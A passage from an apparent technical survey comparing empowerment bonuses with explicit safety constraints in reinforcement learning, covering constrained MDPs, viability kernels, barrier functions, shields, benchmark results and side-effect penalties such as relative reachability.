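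These numbers are encouraging but not conclusive. If the runs are independent, chance would produce a gap like the one between 82% and 89% in roughly one comparison in six, but almost never the gap between 82% and 99%. However, each row describes a single trained agent, and reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from different random starts. This may be why the agent with c = 1 was slower than the more cautious one. The success rate also doesn't distinguish crashes from other failures to arrive.

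A bigger doubt is what caused the improvement. The ordinary drone learns about collisions only by crashing and losing the rest of the episode's reward. The empowered drone's reward draws on 150 simulated flights at a time, and the simulator marks each one as crashed or safe, which provides much more information about collisions. A much simpler reward that subtracted the share of those flights that crash might work just as well, and so might a plain penalty for hitting things, but Daubt and Redder tried neither. They call the study preliminary, and their list of future work includes comparisons with rival methods (such as control barrier functions, which keep a system inside a stated safe set), significance tests and work on hardware.

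The formula can give the drone two bad incentives. With c = 0.5, the drone receives a negative reward at every step in the corridor, and a crash would end these penalties. This evidently did little harm on the 100 maps, but it might in a long corridor with no open space beyond. The second problem arises when the target is in a cramped place. Suppose the target is in the corridor and open space begins at a distance of 1. With c = 1, hovering in the open earns 0.37 × 1.39, or 0.51 per step, while hovering at the target earns 0.41, so the drone does best to stop short of the target.

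### Stopping at the entrance

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, built agents that really do stop short. They put the task into the definition of empowerment itself:

$$\bar{\mathcal{E}}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n \mid s)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n} \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, A^n)\right] \ge \bar{Q}_s$$

Q(s, aⁿ) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s if it takes the action sequence aⁿ and then acts optimally. Q̄ₛ is the lowest average Q the designer will accept from that state. The agent therefore counts its options only under ways of acting that meet this minimum.

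In practice the designer sets a single number μ instead of a threshold for every state. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm then gives more weight to action sequences with a high μQ and to those with distinctive results, and the agent moves to the state with the best combination of the two. A larger μ gives the task more weight, so μ works like 1/β. The agents know their world in advance and plan their moves without learning.

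One of these worlds is a 12-by-12 grid in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The shortest route runs through a tunnel, the other routes are much longer, and a fifth of moves go astray. With a four-step horizon and μ = 0.03, the agent walks up to the tunnel and stops at the entrance. It stops one cell inside with μ = 0.04, and goes through to the goal with μ = 0.17.

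A step towards the goal reduces the cost by one unit, which is worth about μ to the agent. The agent takes the step only if it loses less than about μ in empowerment, and at the tunnel entrance it would lose more than 0.03.

That trade might be sensible if the agent made it only once, but the agent makes it at every step. Each time, it calculates as if it will take the best route to the goal from the next step on. Waiting therefore always appears to delay it by one step, and it waits forever. Its regret grows by 1 at every step, as in Kosoy's trap, although it could walk into the tunnel at any time. Catenacci Volpi and Polani tried to make the calculation consistent with how the agent would behave later, but the results kept oscillating.

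They interpret the halt as a reluctance to commit, with the agent staying in a place that would serve both the present goal and an unknown future one. To test whether this helps, they used a larger grid and moved the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. By then, one agent had set off along the shortest route, through a tunnel, while the other, with μ = 0.03, had taken a longer route through more open space. Over 10,000 runs, the agent with μ = 0.03 did no worse than the other after the goal moved, and perhaps slightly better.

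This is a very direct test of the idea that options are worth keeping when the goal may change, and the benefit is tiny. That benefit must also offset the detours the agent takes when the goal doesn't change, which the comparison leaves out. The benefit may be small partly because every move in this world is reversible, so an agent caught in the tunnel can walk back out. Taking more open routes should help more when some tunnels have one-way doors, but the experiment didn't include any.

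Another experiment is more worrying, because the agent accepts a penalty to keep control of its movements. On a 13-by-13 grid, it can choose between two goals. The path to one crosses penalty cells, which carry a penalty of 1.5 instead of 1. The path to the other crosses slippery cells, where its moves are more likely to fail. With μ = 10.2 the agent crosses the slippery cells, as it would if it cared only about expected reward. With μ = 6.7 it crosses a penalty cell instead. Designers use penalties to mark what is harmful, so if the penalty cells were flower beds, the more empowered agent would damage them.

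### Learning faster at the start

Most reinforcement learning rests on Bellman's optimality principle, by which the value of a state is the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, add a third term to that sum:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha R(s,a) + \beta \log \frac{p(a \mid s', s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

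Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and p(a | s′, s) is the probability that it took a, given that it moved from s to s′. The average logarithm of the second probability divided by the first is the mutual information between the action and the next state. Leibfried and colleagues prove that the equation gives each state a unique value and that repeated updates converge to those values. Setting β to zero recovers the ordinary principle.

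They built two learning algorithms on this. In one, the agent earns the bonus for the influence of its own behaviour. This is effective empowerment, so the argument about traps doesn't apply to it. In the other, a separate policy learns to maximise empowerment, and the agent earns a bonus for being in states where that policy has a lot of influence. This is closer to potential empowerment.

The tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research. Both algorithms learned faster at first on three pendulum tasks. The first also sped up early learning for a simulated four-legged walker, and the second did so for a hopper and a humanoid. Neither consistently beat soft actor-critic, the strongest ordinary method in the comparison. Leibfried and colleagues point out that a task can give high rewards in states with little empowerment, in which case the task reward and empowerment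 push the agent toward different states.

A quicker start could matter for safety, because a robot that is still learning falls often. But the experiments measured reward and didn't count falls. The main graphs plot the best score so far, so they don't show whether the agent later gets worse. The paper also includes the ordinary curves.

Later work has mostly had the same aim. Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi use empowerment to help agents learn tasks that involve tools faster (*Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*). Garg, Myers and colleagues estimate empowerment from previously recorded data and use it to guide exploration (*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, 2026). Their agents learned faster on five combinations of task and data and about as fast as before on the rest.

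Garg and colleagues warn that a plain empowerment bonus can keep an agent from leaving a high-empowerment state. They therefore reward each action according to the highest empowerment the agent reaches anywhere in the episode, before or after that action, so the agent loses nothing by moving on. The highest value would make a poor safety measure, because an agent that reaches a high-empowerment state and then falls into a trap keeps its full bonus. The lowest empowerment along the route would be a better measure of safety. Garg and colleagues also reduce the bonus's weight to zero by halfway through training, because that worked better, so the finished agent has no incentive to keep its options open.

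Their measurements show how a constant bonus can interfere with ordinary work. A robot arm's empowerment falls when it grasps and lifts a block, because the arm has to keep its gripper closed to stay in control of the block, and rises again as the arm puts the block down. A large β therefore discourages the arm from carrying anything.

### Penalties, and real robots

In *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Rifel (2025) proposes penalising moves into states with little empowerment. If such a penalty applied only below a fixed level of empowerment, an agent above that level would gain nothing by delaying its task.

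The plan starts with a pendulum and then moves to a robot arm that picks up and places objects in a workspace with no-go zones. The penalty would be heavy at first, to keep the arm away from danger while it is still clumsy, and lighter later. Rifel intends to measure collisions, retreats from low-control states, successful placements and the amount of training needed. Nobody else has measured all of these together, and they are the right things to measure. The proposal contains only expectations, chiefly that heavier penalties will make learning safer and slower, and no results seem to have followed.

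The no-go zones would be a hard test because an arm inside one may be able to move as freely as anywhere else, in which case its empowerment doesn't drop. Rifel also plans to try explicit penalties near boundaries. Unless the experiment tests the two kinds of penalty separately, it will be hard to tell which one kept the arm out.

Nobody appears to have published a test on a physical robot of whether adding empowerment to the task reward improves safety. The drone in *C-STEP* has flown only in a simulator. A real drone would have to cope with wind, worn motors and obstacles its laser misses.

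### Choosing the weight

The weight β converts between reward and bits, so a value that works in one world is a poor guide to the right value in another. In Catenacci Volpi and Polani's tunnel world, the agent's behaviour changed between μ = 0.03 and μ = 0.17. On their grid with slippery cells, it changed between μ = 6.7 and μ = 10.2, which is at least about 40 times higher. Leibfried and colleagues chose weights of 10 for the reward and 0.1 for the empowerment term from trial runs on two tasks, then used them on all the others.

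Small changes in β, the weight on the added term, can also have sudden effects. *IncentRL* (2026) gives an example that uses a penalty for outcomes that depart from stated preferences instead of empowerment. One action earns a reward of 1 and has a penalty of log 4, while another has no reward or penalty. The agent takes the first action when β is below 1/log 4, about 0.72, and the second when β is above it. A designer who raises β gradually would see no change in task reward until it drops from 1 to 0 at that threshold.

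Any search over the empowerment weight β has to record completed tasks as well as accidents, because the agent with the fewest accidents may be one that never completes its task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports an example with an exploration bonus. Without the bonus, the agent stopped falling altogether, but it never reached the goal within the 128-step limit. Agents with the bonus fell more often but reached the goal. In the same paper, a bonus weight 3.3 times larger destroyed performance.

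Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, uses empowerment when the agent selects an action, instead of giving it a fixed weight in the reward. A policy trained on the task reward proposes several actions, and the agent chooses among them with a preference for those that score higher on a one-step measure of empowerment. The designer can change the strength of this preference at any time without retraining the policy. The best strength differed between two simple tasks. The agent did best with the strongest preference when moving a point to a target, but with no preference when balancing a pole on a cart, even though empowerment alone works well for balancing. The pole starts upright in this task, so exploration only destabilizes it.

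This would also be a convenient way to adjust safety, but Kobayashi used it only to vary the training data and switched it off for the final evaluation. It also can't help if every action the policy proposes leads into a trap.

When reaching the goal ends the episode, even a well-chosen β can give the agent only a limited incentive to avoid traps. In the two-tunnel example, the agent finishes its job only if the bonus for waiting forever, β × 5 / 0.05, is smaller than the reward for the goal. That sum is also the most bonus the agent could lose by falling into a pit. It would lose the goal reward too, but because it collects the bonus only until it reaches the goal, its total loss is still less than one goal reward. Whatever the value of β, an agent that is willing to finish its job therefore can't value staying out of the pit more than the job itself, even though a burnt-out motor is worse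 than an unswept floor and an injured person is far worse.

One remedy is to continue the bonus after the agent reaches the goal, so that the agent does not lose it by finishing. The designer can then make β as large as necessary, provided the agent has as much empowerment at the goal as elsewhere. The other remedy is to set a separate penalty for accidents or a limit on them, and to rely on empowerment only for the dangers that nobody thought to list.

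## Empowerment compared with explicit safety constraints

A safety constraint limits one specified harm, such as accidents, and the agent must stay within that limit however much reward it could earn by exceeding it. Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses this approach. A constraint requires more work from the designer than empowerment does, because someone has to specify the harm, but it can provide a stronger guarantee.

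### A budget for harm

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It is an MDP with a second signal, the cost c, which records harm separately from reward. The cost might be 1 for every step in which a robot touches a person and 0 otherwise. The designer also sets a budget d, and the agent looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

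Suppose a delivery robot can cross a newly seeded lawn, which earns a reward of 10 and does 1 unit of damage, or take the road, which earns 7 and does no damage. If damage may average at most 0.2 units per delivery, the best policy crosses the lawn on one trip in five and earns an average reward of 7.6.

A designer might try to get the same result by subtracting a fixed penalty λ for each unit of cost. The robot then always crosses the lawn if λ is below 3 and never does if λ is above 3. At exactly 3, both choices score the same, so no fixed penalty reliably produces one trip in five. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a general problem, because a penalty sets how harm is weighed against the task, not how much harm occurs. In one of their examples, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. They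 prove that every fixed penalty pushes the solution either to π/2, which breaks the limit, or to 0, which respects it but gives the worst possible value of cos x.

The Lagrangian method adjusts λ during training instead:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

Here C is the cost of the current policy and η is a small step size. With η = 0.1, each trip across the lawn raises λ by 0.08 and each trip by road lowers it by 0.02. Once λ reaches 3, it stays near that value, and the robot makes four trips by road for every trip across the lawn, which exactly meets the budget.

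But the robot still damages the lawn on every fifth trip, because the budget holds only on average. For this reason, Goodall and Belardinelli (*RECREG*, 2026) consider CMDPs often inappropriate for highly safety-critical uses. The robot also exceeds its budget while it learns. If λ starts at zero, it crosses the lawn on each of its first 38 trips. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same problem in a simulated robot that steers around obstacles. A Lagrangian method violated the constraint significantly during training, whether λ started at 0 or 4, while two methods that don't rely on such a multiplier stayed safe.

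### Too late to brake

Safety constraints need to forbid states that make failure unavoidable, as well as the failures themselves. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a car on a slope too steep for its engine to climb. The car hasn't crashed yet, but it will crash whatever the driver does. The paper calls such a state safe but not viable.

The viability kernel is the set of all states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. If failure is permanent, leaving the kernel is irreversible, and it is also a trap whenever failing yields less reward than surviving.

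In a small world, a program can find the kernel by repeatedly removing states, as in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018). Suppose a car drives along a line of cells towards a wall and can't reverse. At each step, the driver changes the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves as many cells as its new speed. The program first removes every state in which all actions hit the wall immediately, such as speed 2 with no free cells ahead. It then removes every state in which each action either hits the wall or leads to a removed state. At speed 3 with two free cells, for example, the driver can avoid the wall for one step by slowing to 2, but the car is then at speed 2 with no free cells. The program repeats this until there are no more states to remove. In the kernel that remains, a car at speed v has at least v(v − 1)/2 free cells ahead, so it needs 3 cells at speed 3 and 6 at speed 4.

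### Overriding the agent

A control barrier function keeps a system inside a stated safe set without planning a whole route. The designer finds a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller then allows only actions for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa\, h(x)$$

where κ is a positive constant. The state can approach the edge, but only ever more slowly. If h is a robot's distance to a wall and κ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.1 from 10 centimetres.

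This choice of h works only for a robot that can change its speed instantly. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second, so its h has to subtract the braking distance. Massiani, Heim and colleagues point out in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) that finding a valid function can be about as hard as designing an optimal controller. But once designers have a valid function, they can combine it with any controller for any task.

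A shield is a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. The shield in Goodall and Belardinelli's *RECREG* has a backup policy trained only to avoid failure. For each action, the shield estimates the chance of failure if the agent took that action and then handed over to the backup. The action goes ahead if this chance is below the allowance for that step, and otherwise the backup policy acts. A designer who accepts a 1% risk over a 100-step episode can allow 0.01% per step. If the estimates are correct and the backup is safe enough at the start, the total risk stays within 1%.

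The strength of the guarantee depends on what information the shield has. If it has the exact transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first step of training. If it estimates them from data, the guarantee is statistical. For a shield that learns the risk directly, without a model, Goodall and Belardinelli prove only that the estimates eventually converge, so the agent may fail before then.

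Classical shields need a model of the surroundings that is pessimistic enough to cover whatever could happen, which limits them to known environments or simple rules. They also assume up-to-date observations. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extended them to handle delayed observations and tested shields in simulated cars, including a shield for automated parking.

### Results on standard tests

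Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared seven methods for limiting cost on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They also included PPO, an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores cost. They trained ten agents with each method on each task, for 500 million steps each, and counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost per episode was below 25. The results for PPO and four of the seven methods were:

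| Method | How it handles cost | Share of tasks on which it was safe | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 of 24 |
| PPO-Lag | Adjusts the penalty with the Lagrangian method | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each change to the policy | 83% | 6 of 24 |
| P3O | Raises the penalty after violations | 71% | 8 of 24 |

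PPO-Lag was the safest method but seldom earned the most reward. The same fixed penalty was safe on 88% of the tasks at the easiest level but only 25% at the hardest. Safer behavior doesn't always reduce performance much. In one example run, PPO cut straight through the arena's hazards and reached 33 goals, while another of the seven methods went around most of the hazards and reached 31.

A budget of 25 is generous, because in tasks where each step in violation adds 1 to the total, a robot that breaks the rule for 24 steps in every episode still counts as safe. The robots also received positions and laser readings. When Tomilin and colleagues gave them camera images instead, no method, not even PPO, learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks.

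*SB-TRPO* (2025) reports a stricter measure, the probability that an episode is safe under hard constraints. On the Point Goal navigation task, SB-TRPO was safe in 68% of episodes and PPO-Lag in 47%. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), an older method that limits the predicted cost of each policy update, was safe in 86%, but its average reward was negative. On an easier task, where a one-legged hopper must obey a speed limit, both SB-TRPO and CPO were safe in essentially every episode.

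Other recent comparisons are consistent with this. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most methods struggle to stay consistently safe because they oscillate around the limit, much as the robot alternates between lawn and road. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to rare, very unsafe episodes. On the Safety Gym tasks, its agents soon got within the limit and stayed there for the rest of training. *CAPSULE* (2026) corrects the agent's actions using a learned model of their effects. It had the fewest violations on a hopper task, while a Lagrangian method had the most and earned more reward because it ignored the constraint.

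Current methods do much better than chance at respecting a generous average limit, but they are much less successful at avoiding every violation. The firm guarantees come from shields and barrier functions, and they hold only if the model they rely on is correct.

### Where empowerment and a constraint disagree

A constraint and an empowerment bonus can recommend the same thing or opposite things:

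| | Satisfies the constraint | Violates the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| High empowerment | A free road: the robot may drive there, and the bonus attracts it | An open lawn marked no-go: the constraint keeps the robot off, but the bonus attracts it |
| Low empowerment | A narrow doorway the robot must use: the constraint lets it through, but the bonus holds it back | A pit: both keep the robot out |

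Most of the examples that made empowerment look safe involve roads and pits. A forbidden lawn is a problem because a robot can still move around on it easily. With a five-step horizon, the robot has 5.93 bits of empowerment on open grass but only 3.46 on a path one cell wide, where it can reach 11 cells. The empowerment bonus is therefore 2.47β higher per step on the grass, and raising β only makes the lawn more attractive.

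The standard tests contain many constraints that don't protect an agent's options. Some of the hazards in *CRAX* are solid, but the robot can drive straight through others and only receives a penalty. Those hazards don't reduce its options, so they don't affect its empowerment. Other tasks set a speed limit or penalize a walking robot for putting certain legs on the ground. Obeying the rule about its legs probably gives the robot less control over its body.

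As with collisions, the designer could write the constraint into the robot's model by hand, for example by making its motors stop when it touches the grass.

Empowerment can also keep an agent from entering narrow passages, such as doorways, that it could get through safely. Catenacci Volpi and Polani's agent stopped at the entrance of a tunnel even though the other routes to its goal were much longer. A constraint against collisions would have let it through as long as it didn't hit the walls.

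### A price is not a limit

Even where empowerment and the constraint agree, as with the pit, the bonus only puts a price on the risk. Let p be the chance that a route ends in the pit, and let E be the most empowerment the robot can ever have. With a discount factor γ, the risk costs the robot at most

$$p \cdot \frac{\beta E}{1-\gamma}$$

in lost bonus. If β = 1, E = 6 bits and γ = 0.99, everything the robot could lose is worth 600, so a 1% risk costs it at most 6. The robot will take the dangerous route if that route raises its expected task reward by more than 6. With β = 10, the price is 60, which a more valuable parcel can still cover. For every β, there is a task reward large enough to buy the risk. Under a constraint that limits the chance of falling to 0.1%, the route is forbidden whatever the parcel is worth.

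*SafeDojo* (2026), on training robots controlled by vision-language-action models, makes the same criticism of fixed penalties. A penalty doesn't enforce a boundary, so training can still favour high-reward behaviour that exceeds the cost budget.

*Safe Value Functions* proves, however, that a large enough fixed penalty can enforce safety if the penalty is on failure itself, rewards are bounded and the dynamics are deterministic. For example, suppose the reward is between 0 and 1 per step, γ is 0.99, and a robot that leaves the viability kernel fails within 50 steps. The robot's total discounted reward can't exceed 100, and discounting leaves at least about 60% of the penalty by the time the robot fails. Any penalty above about 165 therefore outweighs everything the robot could gain by failing. A larger penalty does no harm in theory, because a robot that never fails never incurs it.

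A penalty on failure doesn't change how the robot ranks safe routes, but an empowerment bonus can. The robot receives the bonus in every state, so raising its weight β also affects the robot's choices among safe states. With a large enough β, the robot would stay out of the pit however much reward it had to give up, but it might also refuse to use the doorway or finish its job.

The exception also has limits. If the robot could survive for 500 steps after leaving the kernel, the same calculation would require a penalty of about 15,000. If some risk is unavoidable, the robot again trades the penalty off against the rest of its objective.

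*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had both a penalty for failure and a bonus for keeping options open. The bonus was the entropy of the agent's choice of action, as in the path-occupancy agents described earlier, so it wasn't empowerment. On a grid with a cliff, agents with a larger bonus weight walked farther from the edge and took longer to reach the target. In another test, a pendulum earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, an angle at which its motor was too weak to keep it from falling. With a larger bonus weight, it stayed closer to upright and survived stronger disturbances than those in its training.

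That is good evidence that valuing options can add a safety margin to an explicit penalty. But Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues also found that a high enough bonus weight outweighs any fixed penalty and makes the agent less safe, so the penalty has to grow with the bonus. Some hoppers with a large bonus weight stood still. An empowerment bonus wouldn't reward random actions in the same way, but it would also compete with the penalty and the task.

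### Requiring a minimum of empowerment

If a price is the problem, the designer could set a limit on empowerment itself and forbid every state in which it falls below some threshold. This is roughly the reverse of Catenacci Volpi and Polani's method, which maximises empowerment subject to a minimum expected reward. The car and the wall show whether such a threshold would recover the viability kernel. The table counts all crashes as a single outcome:

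| Speed | Free cells | In the viability kernel? | One-step empowerment | Three-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | Yes | 1.58 bits | 4.52 bits |
| 3 | 8 | Yes | 1.58 bits | 3.46 bits |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 2 | No | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 5 | 9 | No | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |

With a one-step horizon, no empowerment threshold separates the cars that can still stop from those that can't. The car at speed 2 with one free cell can stop and the car at speed 3 with two free cells can't, but both have 1 bit of empowerment. A three-step horizon separates these two, but not the doomed car at speed 5 from the cars that can only just stop. If the top speed is 5, the horizon has to be at least four steps. Every doomed car then has zero empowerment and every other car has at least 1 bit, so any threshold in between recovers the kernel exactly.

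So a minimum empowerment threshold can work as a safety constraint, but only if the horizon covers the slowest failure, nothing happens by chance, all failures count as one outcome, and every viable state offers at least two outcomes. A robot locked safely into its charging dock for longer than the horizon breaks the last condition, because it has zero empowerment. The threshold also has to be very low. A threshold of 2 bits would forbid the car from stopping right beside the wall and rule out going through most narrow doorways.

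When outcomes are random, a state's empowerment no longer determines whether it is in the viability kernel. Suppose a robot on ice can reach 25 cells but has a 5% chance of sliding into a pit whatever it does. Its empowerment is 0.95 × 4.64, or 4.41 bits. On dry ground it can reach only 13 cells, which gives 3.70 bits, but it can stay there safely forever. A threshold of 4 bits would allow the robot on the ice but not on the dry ground, even though only the dry ground is in the kernel.

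Errors in the estimates can also cause unnecessary stops. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 bits and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 bits. A state with 1 bit of empowerment then fails about 2% of checks. A robot that works in such a state and checks once a second would stop about 80 times an hour.

The right threshold also depends on the strength of the motors. Salge and colleagues found in their 2013 survey that changing a pendulum's power limit can reverse the ranking of two states. For example, suppose that in a Gaussian channel the agent can influence one direction strongly in state A (σ² = 4) and two directions moderately in state B (σ² = 2 each). With a power limit of 1, A has 1.16 bits of empowerment and B has 1. With a limit of 4, A has 2.04 bits and B has 2.32. A threshold set for one motor can therefore allow the wrong states after an upgrade.

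Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, calculated empowerment and the viability kernel in a small ring-shaped world and found that both collapsed along the same boundary as noise increased. This supports the threshold less than it appears to, because the agreement follows partly from how Tsiokos measured empowerment. The measure is the median over states inside the viability kernel, and an empty kernel has no states to take a median of.

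*A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) shows that, to match the kernel, a count of options must include only actions that keep the agent viable. The paper measures the volume of these actions. From any state where this volume is above a chosen minimum, the agent can keep choosing actions that maintain that minimum indefinitely. But this measure needs a definition of failure to determine which actions to count, whereas empowerment also counts actions that lead to failure, such as driving into the wall.

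### Hazards nobody listed

The case for empowerment is strongest for failures that explicit constraints don't cover. Somebody has to write each constraint or label the failures from which an agent can learn it. The constraints in *CRAX* cover hazards, speed, height, contact with the ground and boundaries, which its designers anticipated. A warehouse robot might have constraints against hitting people and shelves but none against driving down a ramp that it can't climb back up. It could obey every constraint and still get stuck at the bottom.

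Calculating empowerment requires only a model of the dynamics. If the robot's model includes the slope and the strength of its motors, its empowerment is lower at the bottom of the ramp than above it, as long as there is less room at the bottom, even if nobody has identified the ramp as a hazard. The same calculation would cover a hole or a cable that catches in the wheels, and it would still apply in another building.

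This advantage is real but limited. The robot's model has to predict the loss of control, and it may do so badly if the robot has never encountered a steep ramp. The ramp might even lead to a large basement, which would raise the robot's empowerment. Some empowerment methods also use a list of failures. *C-STEP* doesn't require the designer to describe the safe states, but its simulator has to report which flights end in a crash. Of the unlisted hazards, empowerment covers only those that restrict the robot itself, so it wouldn't protect the lawn.

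Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest using empowerment as an "early warning metric" for an agent that is approaching the limits of its viability. This use requires much less of empowerment than a threshold that forbids states. In the car example, three-step empowerment at speed 3 falls from 4.52 to 3.46 bits when the car has eight cells left, five cells before the last point at which it can stop. One-step empowerment doesn't change until the car is past that point. The warning is therefore useful only if the horizon covers the time the agent needs to recover. *C-STEP* uses the same rule to choose the horizon.

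A false alarm also does less harm than a false prohibition. If empowerment drops at a doorway, the robot can slow down, check its sensors or ask a person, and then go through. The same pause could save the robot if empowerment drops at the top of an unfamiliar ramp.

Empowerment could also supplement constraints when the agent chooses actions. A shield would first rule out every action that violates a stated limit, and an empowerment bonus would then favor the remaining actions that keep more options open. The task reward could still outweigh the bonus, but the shield would still block violations of the stated limit. *C-STEP* proposes combining its reward with established safety methods in this way, though it doesn't test the combination.

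Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of empowerment with an explicit constraint method. Even *C-STEP*, the most direct test of empowerment for safety, compares its drones only with a drone that has no empowerment reward. A test limited to hazards specified in the constraint would favour the constraint, because its designer already knew what the agent had to avoid. To test the argument for empowerment, researchers would also have to include hazards that the constraint doesn't specify, and count accidents, completed tasks and false alarms for each method alone and for the two together.

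## Irreversible changes to the world outside the agent

A robot that knocks over and breaks a vase can still cross the room as before. If it senses only its own position, its empowerment doesn't change. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require. Researchers have tried several ways to discourage side effects, including an early proposal to reduce the agent's empowerment.

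### Penalising influence

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that they would prefer an office-cleaning robot not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. The bucket gives the robot more ways to affect the room, so they considered subtracting empowerment from the task reward instead of adding it.

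Giving an agent more empowerment can keep it from getting trapped, but it can also let the agent do more damage. Mohamed and Rezende's agents picked up a key because it let them reach more states. That is good for an agent that doesn't yet know its task and might get stuck. But a robot with a key can also reach more things it could break, which matters more to someone who already has a task for it and wants the building left intact. Maximising empowerment responds to the first concern and minimising it to the second.

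Amodei and colleagues themselves concluded that the penalty wouldn't quite work, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world rather than how much the agent changes it. If an agent's only choice is whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses, its empowerment is at most 1 bit, the same as if the button switched off a desk lamp. Conversely, if somebody in the room writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at its maximum, even though it affects only a notepad.

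The penalty can also encourage destruction. Say a robot can reach 13 cells and can break a nearby vase on the way to any of them without slowing down. That makes 26 outcomes, or 4.70 bits. Once the vase is broken, only 13 outcomes remain, or 3.70 bits, so breaking it reduces the penalty by one bit's worth at every later step. An agent that maximises empowerment has the opposite incentive and would leave this vase alone. However, the objection about the button applies to maximising too, because such an agent would give up the power supply of a million houses for anything that adds more than 1 bit of empowerment.

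### The box in the corner

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small test of whether agents avoid irreversible side effects. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, and the box can't be moved out again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back. A separate score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall.

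Leike and colleagues trained agents with two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both agents learned to earn a high reward without taking into account whether the box could be moved again. The researchers expected this because the reward doesn't depend on the box.

An empowerment bonus would discourage the agent from pushing the box into a corner, where it can no longer be moved, provided the agent senses the box and has a long enough horizon. Leike and colleagues instead proposed refining the penalty so that the agent would minimise only the "destructive" part of its empowerment. To measure this part, one would calculate how many bits the agent's actions reveal about how much information, or "value", the world gains or loses from the present state to the future one. In principle, this would distinguish moving a chair from burning it. But they left the measure for later research, and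 if "value" means what people care about, somebody has to specify it, which a general measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Taking the sushi

Nothing in the box test changes by itself. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) added a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent has to reach a goal elsewhere, and it can do so just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt.

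When a person eats a dish of sushi, the change is irreversible and the agent can no longer move the dish. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to take the sushi before the person eats it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They accept that maximising empowerment would discourage irreversible side effects, but it would also reward the agent for preventing irreversible events that it should leave alone.

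One fix is to compare the agent's empowerment with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and to penalise only a decrease. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues found that this penalty can still miss irreversible changes. Suppose the agent takes the sushi off the belt and puts a vase there instead, and the vase breaks at the end of the belt. If the agent could have put the vase in any of ten places, and can now put the sushi in any of the same ten, its empowerment is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, in both cases. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the vase is broken and the person didn't get the sushi.

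The problem is that empowerment counts outcomes without recording which ones they are. A loss in one place can cancel a gain in another.

### Which states are lost

Relative reachability, the measure Krakovna and colleagues proposed, keeps track of each state separately. It starts from how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

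N is the number of steps policy π takes to get there. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and one the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state b:

$$d(s;b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y} \max\big(R(b;y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big)$$

Only losses add to the penalty, and gains elsewhere don't offset them. If the world of the swapped vase has just the 20 states described above, the agent can no longer reach 10 of them. With γ = 1, which ignores how long it takes to reach each state, the penalty is 0.5, whereas the difference in empowerment was zero.

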